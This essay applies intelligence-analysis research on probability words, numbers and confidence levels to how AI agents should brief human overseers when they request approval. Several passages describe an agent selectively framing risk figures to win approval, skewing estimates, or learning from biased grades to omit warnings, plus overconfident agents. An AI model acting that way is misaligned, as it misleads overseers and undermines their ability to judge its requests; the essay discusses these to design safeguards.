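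In the smaller experiment, 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security searched fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot and wrote a 250-word report on what they found. The full version of their tool gave them the original documents and more ways to explore the topics in them.

| | Officers, full version | Officers, basic version | Analysts, full version | Analysts, basic version |
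|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST score (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The officers with the full version trusted the tool more and thought it less risky, though a second trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. They were not significantly more accurate. Judging by the published averages and their spread, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from roughly zero to a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. They also took longer per decision, 13.3 seconds compared with 11.3. The analysts with the basic version wrote slightly better reports, but the groups had only 11 and 12 people, so this could easily be chance.

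The features may raise trust even in people who have never used the tool. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an early design in which 43 online participants only watched a video tour. Those who saw the full version trusted it more, although they had no experience of its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also mention a closer analysis of the photograph experiment, which suggests that the features can improve decisions, depending on how people interact with the tool.

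More trust is good only if the tool deserves it. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, an earlier version of the same study, that they did not examine whether people's trust matched the tool's performance. If a fuller briefing had the same effect on overseers, they would approve more requests, both good and bad, without getting better at telling them apart.

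Neither experiment involved an agent asking for permission, so this is only a warning. A better test would randomly give overseers either plain requests or requests that follow the nine standards, include some bad requests of each kind, and compare how well overseers tell bad requests from good ones (d′). Research on AI in intelligence work has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found no paper that measured whether AI support makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

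### Criticism and proposals for reform

Some critics argue that the standards added nothing to what good analysts already did. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raise the more serious objection that the agencies accepted the profession's norms without testing them properly. They argue that the norms came from prominent insiders who had good psychological insights but did not turn them into testable hypotheses, and that the agencies relied on those insiders' authority. They suggest that some of the recommended practices may even make analysis worse.

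Robert Cardillo, a former deputy director of national intelligence, defended ICD 203 in 2010, saying it made analysis more rigorous and held analysts and managers accountable. Both sides could be partly right, since a rule can make it easier to hold someone responsible for a bad report without making reports more accurate. Accountability would be useful for agents too. If an agent has to write down "8%" and "nobody opens the table by hand", its developer can later find out which statement was wrong, which a bare prompt wouldn't allow.

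The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief supports the principles behind the standards but warns that following them could become a "performative" exercise. It criticizes the placement of relevance to the decision-maker, which is fifth of the nine standards and appears on the sixth page of an eight-page document. It says analysts who use AI should record the input data, their prompts and their reasons for choosing a particular model. It also calls for dashboards and graphics to show uncertainty, because a polished image can make weak evidence look certain.

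These proposals would suit agents. An agent often relies on the work of other agents, and an overseer should know when a key claim comes from another model rather than a document or a test. The point about relevance also supports putting an action's consequences near the top of a request. But the piece does not test whether its changes would improve decisions, so Mandel and Tetlock's objection also applies to them.

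### The CIA's retracted reports

On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director reached the same conclusion. According to the CIA, the reports did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations.

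The CIA released redacted versions of three of them: one from 2021 on women's role in white extremist recruitment, one from 2015 on pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one from 2020 on contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

An outsider can't tell from the announcement whether the reviewers applied the standards or used them to punish analysis they disliked. ICD 203 does forbid analysts to shape their assessments to suit an agenda, and agencies are supposed to review their reports, so the standards may have worked as intended. But the announcement left out which of the nine standards each report had broken and which passages were at fault, and it came with only three of the 19 reports. The people who judged the reports for political bias were the president's advisers and the CIA's own leaders.

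Others see political pressure from the current leadership. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) summarises a July report in The Atlantic in which CIA employees said that pressure from the top had undermined the agency over the past year. Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to stay silent. Such pressure would give analysts a reason to avoid certain subjects however well they followed the standards, though it would not prove that the 19 reports were sound.

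A company that grades its agent's requests could have a smaller version of this problem. If the team that does the grading also wants faster approvals, it could mark down warnings as "unbalanced", and an agent trained on those grades would learn to leave warnings out. If graders had to name the standard and the sentence that broke it, someone outside the team could at least check their work.

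## Saying how likely something is

An agent that estimates an 8% chance of losing a needed record can tell the overseer "8%", or it can call a loss "very unlikely" or "a real possibility". US intelligence analysts have argued since the 1950s about whether to use numbers or words, and two of their best-known misunderstandings came from using words.

### "Serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, how likely that meant an attack was. Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues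 on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about a 20% chance of an attack to about 80%.

The writers' disagreement troubled Kent more than the reader's mistake. They had chosen a phrase without agreeing on how likely the event was, and nobody noticed because the phrase fit all their estimates. The same thing can happen when a second model checks an agent's request. If the agent writes that a loss is "possible", the checker can agree while assigning it a quite different probability.

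Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five terms, each tied to a percentage and a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They also wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision. Kent eventually gave up trying to get everyone to use the same vocabulary.

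The second misunderstanding concerned the Bay of Pigs. In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a force of Cuban exiles, and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that they privately put the chance at about 30%. The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and authorised the invasion, which failed.

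The evaluation did warn that the arrangements for supplying the landing were "marginal at best" and that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. But it also gave a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, so the reader had to work out the overall chance of success. Stating the 30% figure would have made that unnecessary. Kennedy would still have had to judge whether 30% was good enough, given the benefits of success and the harm failure would do.

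### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

In January 1976, the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency began a trial of putting percentages in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to Pentagon officials who were tired of phrases like "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too. Each judgment in the trial had a percentage for the chance that it was right and a letter (A, B or C) for the analyst's confidence in the sources.

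The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said the numbers made them more confident in the information. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began attaching percentages to all major judgments in one of its main report series. But because only 17% of readers replied, the respondents may mostly have been people who cared about the subject. The survey also didn't measure whether the percentages helped readers understand the reports or make better decisions.

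The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended, but the officials who had pushed for it left during 1977. An April 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts worried that percentages made hunches seem more precise than they were. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track consistently whether its judgments were right.

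Mathis's last point matters most for agents. Without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell whether events an analyst gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, so the number has little advantage over a word. By 2015 the DIA had reversed its position and told analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood.

A smaller trial in Canada went better. From 2004 to 2011, an intelligence unit there added scores out of ten to its verbal estimates, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its head reported that the analysts resisted at first but got used to the numbers, and that they drew more attention to the judgments.

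### The seven ranges

ICD 203 took a middle course in 2015. Analysts choose from two sets of words, and each word stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
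| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms, and a report that mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Analysts describe their confidence in the evidence separately, using different terms.

On this scale, an 8% chance of loss and a 19% chance are both "very unlikely". On Kent's older chart, "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points, so Kent could have described the 8% chance by writing that the company will almost certainly not lose a needed record. Both descriptions would be correct on their own scales, but Kent's is far more reassuring.

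### How people read the scale

A scale only helps readers who know it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, understood four of the ICD 203 terms: "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one predicting that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind.

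The researchers randomly assigned participants to four formats. One group saw only the term. A second could click a link to the full table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
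| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hovering text helped little, partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the group with the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap was only 44% with the link and 49% with the hovering text. So an agent's developer should not expect a glossary or an information icon to make a vague word clear.

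The overlap measure is stricter than it sounds because it divides the part the two ranges share by the total span they cover. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%. If a participant took it to mean 1 to 15%, the shared part is 5 to 15% and the total span is 1 to 20%, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%. A narrow answer can score low even if it lies entirely inside the official range. An answer of 8 to 12%, for example, would score only 4 ÷ 15, or 27%.

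In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore re-analysed the same data by measuring what share of the participant's own range falls inside the official one. By that measure, the first answer scores 10 ÷ 14, or 71%, and the second scores 100%. Agreement rose in every format with this measure, but the effect of the format did not depend on which measure they used. The original formula therefore partly explains the low scores in the first study, but not the advantage of the brackets.

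Mandel and Irwin also ran an experiment with 1,202 people to test whether words add anything to numbers. Participants read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast expressed the likelihood as a word ("likely"), a word with a range, or a range alone ("60%–90%"), all from NATO's five-step scale. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement than the word alone, and adding the word to the range gave no further benefit.

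Another remedy is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people interpret probability words, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. This reduces misunderstanding about which probabilities a word covers, but each word still covers a range of them.

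### Words that hint at what to do

A probability word also directs the reader's attention toward an event happening or not happening, a property psychologists call directionality. "There is some chance that someone will need these records" and "it is doubtful that anyone will need these records" could both describe an 8% chance. But the first makes the reader think about the records being needed and sounds like a reason to keep the table, while the second makes the reader think about them not being needed and sounds like permission to delete it.

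Describing the same probability in positive or negative words can greatly change what people decide. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was "some possibility" as when it was "quite uncertain", even though a control group assigned the two phrases the same probabilities. In their own study, negative words were also harder to interpret. People's best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for agents because most of the risks they need to report are small.

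In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) examined how directionality affects a forecaster's reputation. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial advisor, who said that a stock either was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Participants then learned that they had not invested and whether the stock had risen or fallen. They found the advisor who gave a number more credible if the stock had risen, and the one who said "unlikely" more credible if it had fallen. For forecasts of "likely" or "about a 70% chance", the format made no difference.

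Collins and Mandel think the advisor gets more of the blame or the credit because "unlikely" amounts to advice not to buy. In a second experiment, which supported this explanation, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. They conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and arguments for the advice.

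This creates a bad incentive for anyone who designs an agent to win its users' trust. When a well-calibrated agent calls a loss "unlikely", usually no loss follows, and users give the agent more credit than if it had stated a number. They may come to prefer an agent that writes vaguely, until one of the rare losses occurs.

Numbers have directionality too. They usually draw attention to the event they describe, even when they are low, so "an 8% chance of losing a needed record" emphasises the loss, while "a 92% chance that nobody will miss anything" emphasises safety. An agent could choose whichever figure favours its proposal without saying anything false. The simplest safeguard is to require it to always state the chance of harm.

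### What numbers add

Forecasting tournaments provide the strongest evidence that precise numbers carry information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a coarser category and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. Rounding would not worsen the scores if the extra precision carried no information.

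| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 ranges | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Three (low, medium, high) | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two (as in "we judge that…") | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentages look large because their scores were already so good, but the pattern holds for everyone. Labeling risks as low, medium or high in a request leaves out much of what a competent forecaster knows, and writing "I believe this is safe" leaves out more.

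For ordinary forecasters, however, rounding to the seven official ranges worsened scores by less than 1%, averaged over all questions. That figure assumes a reader who takes each word to mean the middle of its range, which readers in the Wintle experiment often did not do. Rounding also matters much more for good forecasters when the probability is very low. With seven equal categories, the superforecasters' scores for forecasts below about 14% became 86% worse on average. Ordinary forecasters' scores in that range became 3.4% worse on average, but improved slightly at the median. Fine distinctions between small risks are therefore of little use unless the forecaster is skilled enough to make them.

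The second argument for numbers is that an overseer can calculate with them. Nobody can multiply $300,000 by "very unlikely".

### The case against numbers

The oldest objection to giving a percentage is that it looks more scientific than it is. A standard textbook on intelligence questions whether anything but greater conviction separates a 7-in-10 chance from a 6-in-10 chance. If readers mistake a precise guess for a measurement, they may take more risks or stop looking for further evidence.

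*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the probabilities given either in words ("likely") or as percentages ("65%"). They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

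Officials were not more willing to support risky operations when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. In one group, 199 officials each read a single version of the hostage rescue. Average support for the operation was 5.33 among those given words and 4.52 among those given numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11, respectively. In the other group, 208 officials read about three operations, and the format had no significant overall effect on their support. A larger online sample of the public was also less supportive when given numbers.

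This may reflect the number the researchers chose rather than a tendency of numbers to make people cautious. They translated "likely" as 65%, but in the Wintle study people's average estimate for "likely" was about 73 to 75%. Officials who read the word that way would have thought the rescue had better odds than those who saw the number, and so would have supported it more. Either way, the result counts against the fear that percentages give people false assurance. It doesn't show that numbers improve decisions, because the experiment had no right answers and a more cautious overseer will also refuse some good requests.

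In a second experiment, officials and members of the public estimated probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from the seven words, especially if they were poor at estimating. A phrase like "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%, so it limits the error when somebody is too sure. The researchers thought training might correct the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) later found, in a study of 1,894 national security officials, that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

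Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Words are easier to produce and harder to prove wrong. Even the weather forecasters whom General Wilson admired have gone back to words in some settings. In a sample of US National Weather Service tweets, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. When an agent briefs an overseer, the overseer's preference for numbers should count for more, because the agent has no reputation that deserves protection from its own forecasts.

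Some overseers are uncomfortable with numbers, and in the Wintle study, people with weaker numerical skills agreed less with the official ranges. This is a reason for the agent to do the arithmetic for them.

### The probability at which approval stops paying

Whether 8% is too high depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit if the action goes well, L the loss if it goes badly, and p the chance that it goes badly. Approving pays on average only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

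(1 − p) × B > p × L

which rearranges to

p < B ÷ (B + L)

For the old customer table, B is $20,000 and L is $300,000, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 320, or 6.25%. Every additional percentage point of risk costs $3,200.

| Chance of loss | Official term | Average result of approving |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | almost no chance | gain of $10,400 |
| 5% | almost no chance or very unlikely | gain of $4,000 |
| 8% | very unlikely | loss of $5,600 |
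| 12.5% | very unlikely | loss of $20,000 |
| 20% | very unlikely or unlikely | loss of $44,000 |

"Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20%, and the threshold falls within that range. An agent can therefore use the official term correctly and honestly without telling the overseer whether the risk is above or below the threshold, which the overseer needs to know. In ordinary English, the phrase also sounds like a reason to go ahead, even though the overseer should refuse across most of the range.

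The problem gets worse as the possible loss grows. For a loss of $1 million, the threshold would be about 2%, which falls inside "almost no chance". For $5 million, it would be 0.4%, below the bottom of the scale. The intelligence agencies' scale divides the middle of the range into useful steps, but the actions that most need approval often require the overseer to distinguish one small risk from another.

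A request could put the comparison in two sentences:

> There is about an 8% chance that someone will need a deleted record within a year. Deleting the table is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 6%.

The second sentence makes the agent's assumptions easier to challenge. An overseer who knows that a lost record would cost $600,000 rather than $300,000 can see that the threshold should be about half as high. The formula treats every dollar alike, so a small company that could not survive a $300,000 loss should set its threshold below 6%. It also compares deleting the table only with leaving it alone, when testing the backup first might be better than either.

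An agent may not be able to justify a figure as exact as 8%. Forecasters in the tournaments mostly used round numbers too, with about three-quarters of their forecasts at multiples of five percentage points. Suppose the agent can say only that the risk is between 4 and 12%, with no value more plausible than another. The average is still 8%, and approving loses $5,600 on average. But because the range includes the threshold, better information could change the decision, so the overseer has a reason to ask for it. If the range were 10 to 15%, more precision wouldn't change the decision, because every value in that range leads to a refusal. The agent should therefore show both the range and its single best estimate.

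### Whether an agent's probabilities mean anything

All this assumes that an agent's 8% is related to how often losses happen. A language model can express a probability in two ways. It generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of each answer. It can also write a number or a phrase, as it does in a request for approval. The two probabilities may differ, and the overseer normally sees only the written one.

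*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. Readers of the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the models' own, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

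The models had information about their own reliability that their ordinary prose left out. This suggests that a longer briefing from an agent may raise approval simply by being longer, much as the fuller tools in the Salehi experiments raised trust without a significant gain in performance. But the questions in the Steyvers study had known answers, and the models are older than those that run agents today. A model's internal probabilities may be a much poorer guide to forecasts about a particular company, such as the chance that somebody will want an old customer record next year.

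Agents seem to be poor at forecasting their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task, and found them overconfident throughout. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If such an agent gave 77% as its estimate for every task, its Brier score would be about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when they were told to look for bugs while assessing the work.

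The last finding is easy to apply. An agent could be required to search for ways the action might go wrong before it states a risk. In the deletion case, that might mean looking for yearly reports that use the table. Developers can also reward calibrated statements in training, although an agent seeking approval still has other reasons to skew its estimates.

Overconfidence matters most close to the threshold. If the agent had put the chance of loss at 3%, approval would look worth $10,400, but it would lose money if the true risk were a little more than twice as high. An overseer can't detect an error of that size by reading the request, but a developer can by recording each stated probability and what happened afterwards, which the DIA failed to do consistently. If people needed the records in 16 of 100 cases where the agent had said 8%, the software could show overseers 16% the next time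 it said 8%.

A hundred cases are about enough for that correction, since an agent whose 8% estimate is right would usually see between 3 and 13 losses. They are far too few for rarer disasters. Suppose an agent says the chance is 0.2% but the true figure is 0.8%, above the 0.4% threshold for a $5 million loss. After 100 such actions, there is still a 45% chance that nothing has gone wrong.

For risks like these, an agent often has no sound basis for a number and should say so, as Kent wanted analysts to do by using the word "possible" on its own. The threshold still shows the overseer what they would have to believe to approve. With $5 million at stake against a benefit of $20,000, they would have to believe the action would go wrong less than once in about 250 attempts.

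## Saying how good the evidence is

Suppose an agent has seen a nightly job fail in 50 of its last 100 runs and estimates a 50% chance of failure tonight. A new agent that has never seen the job run, and treats every failure rate as equally plausible, would also estimate 50%. If the job then fails, the experienced agent's estimate rises to 50.5% and the new agent's to 67%. (Both figures come from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one failure and one success to the record before calculating the failure rate.) The experienced agent's overseer might as well decide now, because one more run would barely change the agent's estimate. The new agent's overseer should first run the job a few times where a failure would do no harm.

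Intelligence analysts call the 50% a likelihood and use "confidence" to describe how sound its basis is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, imagine an analyst estimating whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose power that year. If she had plenty of good evidence on both sides, she could say with high confidence that the odds were even, and one more report would hardly change her mind. If she had very little evidence, she might also say the odds were even, but her confidence should be low, and policymakers might prefer to wait.

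ODNI's ICD 203 prohibits giving a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. An agent would break this rule by writing "I have high confidence that a loss is unlikely," which a hurried overseer could read as one emphatic assurance. It is clearer to write "There is an 8% chance of a loss. I have low confidence in that figure because nobody has tested the backup for four months."

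A 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear programme shows what happens when writers mix up likelihood and confidence. Its opening pages defined both terms properly, but its main judgments used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same claim. For example, the agencies had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a reader could not tell whether this left a 20% or a 60% chance that Iran was pursuing weapons.

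### What agencies mean by "moderate confidence"

Intelligence agencies that put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences still disagreed about what the confidence levels mean. A National Intelligence University study, written in about 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), traces their attempts to agree. Most agencies used high, moderate and low. All of them gave most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that somebody was deceiving them. One agency could therefore assign "high confidence" where another assigned "moderate" on the same evidence. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports.

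Senior readers complained, and in 2013 officials told analysts to separate the two kinds of statement in the most prominent reports. The rule went into ICD 203 in 2015, but agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. One analyst thought the trouble came from using one scale for ideas that need at least two. The study discusses clarifying the levels, rebuilding them, replacing them or leaving them alone, and recommends more research before anyone chooses.

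A developer who tells an agent to label its claims "high", "moderate" or "low" would probably run into the same problems. Trained analysts with written guidance did not use the words consistently, and an overseer cannot tell which criteria an agent applied.

### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In March 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives their answers, drawing on published accounts of the meeting. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%.

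Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he concluded that the odds were about even. He recalled that it was "still a 55-45 situation" (KUER, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have arrived at a higher number. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. The chance of drawing red is the average, 60%. Anyone who calls it 50% is giving extra weight to the 40% urn with no reason to think they are more likely to have picked it. If the higher figure is twice as credible as the lower one, the answer is a weighted average of about 67%.

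Estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. The lowest came from a "Red Team", a group ordered to challenge the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser think it should have counted for less. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. The 69% may also be too low because it counts the 80% estimate only once, although most people in the room held it.

They suggest that Obama may have lowered the probability out of caution, or fallen back on 50/50 because the discussion was confusing. Caution should affect the decision, not the probability. If an agent raises its estimate of the chance of losing $300,000 from 8% to 12% because the loss would be terrible, an overseer who multiplies 12% by $300,000 counts the severity of the loss twice.

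Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. When several agents investigate different parts of a question, one of them should therefore combine the evidence and make a new estimate rather than average the others' numbers.

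Obama's advisers had the same intelligence. Morell told him that the counterterrorism officials trusted their judgment after recent successes, while Morell himself had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the mistaken Iraq assessments. Averaging their estimates would have hidden this difference. In 2014, Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the president to receive one probability and one statement of how much it might change. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), they also wanted analysts to describe the range of reasonable opinion, partly because a gap between estimates prompts the reader to ask what caused it.

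The later advice suits agents better, provided the combined figure comes first. A request could read, "The chance of a loss is about 8%. A second model's estimate was 15% because it gives less weight to a four-month-old backup test." The overseer then has a number to use and a specific disagreement to look into.

Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show which adviser had judged the evidence best, because a well-founded 60% estimate and a careless 95% one both come true more often than not.

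### How far an estimate could move

Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2014 paper proposes a more practical meaning for confidence: how much an estimate might shift in response to information that analysts could still obtain. They call this responsiveness. They illustrate it with three invented reports, each of which puts the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%:

| What analysts could still learn | Where the estimate might stand in a month |
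|---|---|
| Very little | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Something | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) |
| Possibly the answer | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) |

A president who read the top report would gain little by waiting, but one who read the bottom report would have a 50% chance of finding out for certain within a month.

In every row, the possible future estimates average 70%. They have to, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it. This gives developers a simple way to spot an agent whose estimates are inconsistent. If an agent puts the risk of deletion at 8% and expects a backup test to lower that figure whatever the result, it should already be stating a lower figure.

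Confidence in this sense depends on the time and money available. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that these limits on gathering more intelligence were the only major change in the uncertainty, and that they decided the matter.

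President Bush faced the opposite situation in 2007, when he received reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Analysts were more confident of this than they later were about bin Laden. But the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching, and Bush decided not to strike.

The Syrian case also shows why the word "confidence" causes trouble. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. The National Intelligence University study calls almost the same combination nonsensical. Its invented example is a judgment, made with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow.

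Both positions make sense because they use "low confidence" differently. If it means that an estimate is responsive to new evidence, then low confidence in a near-certainty is close to a contradiction. A 97% estimate can't move much on average, since it can fall to zero at most three times in 100. But Hayden meant that he lacked direct evidence, and someone can be nearly certain of something from background knowledge alone.

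When confidence is measured by responsiveness, a pure guess counts as a high-confidence estimate if nobody can learn anything more about the question. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this for questions such as whether the United States and China will go to war by a given year. But an overseer who reads "high confidence" will think the evidence is strong. An agent can avoid this by leaving out the label and saying what check could change the estimate, how long the check takes and what the estimate would be after each result.

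Decision-makers do seem to understand information of this kind. For their 2017 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 223 national security professionals about three proposed operations, including a hostage rescue. The descriptions varied the probability, the reliability of the evidence, the amount of disagreement among analysts and whether further investigation could substantially change the estimate. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that decision-makers should gather more information first:

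| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts largely agreed | 5.19 | 4.31 |
| Analysts disagreed | 5.32 | 5.01 |

When analysts agreed, participants were much more willing to act if they would learn little by waiting, but when analysts disagreed, participants wanted to wait even if the estimate was unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but it could be harmful, because hostages may be moved while everyone waits for research that won't settle the disagreement. The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether the extra information improved anyone's decisions.

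### What the Iraq estimate left out

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) reached similar conclusions.

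Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Iraq had lied to United Nations inspectors, had not accounted for all its old weapons, and was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses. From this they assumed that it was hiding active programmes. The commission thought this was a reasonable hypothesis that analysts had come to presume was true.

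The estimate depended on this assumption but did not present it as one. An honest version might have read, "We assume that Iraq still has the weapons it has not accounted for. If that is wrong, we have little evidence that it has any."

The unstated assumption also changed how analysts read new evidence. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission said they had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". Where the estimate acknowledged uncertainty, it sometimes suggested the danger was even greater, such as by warning that the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts.

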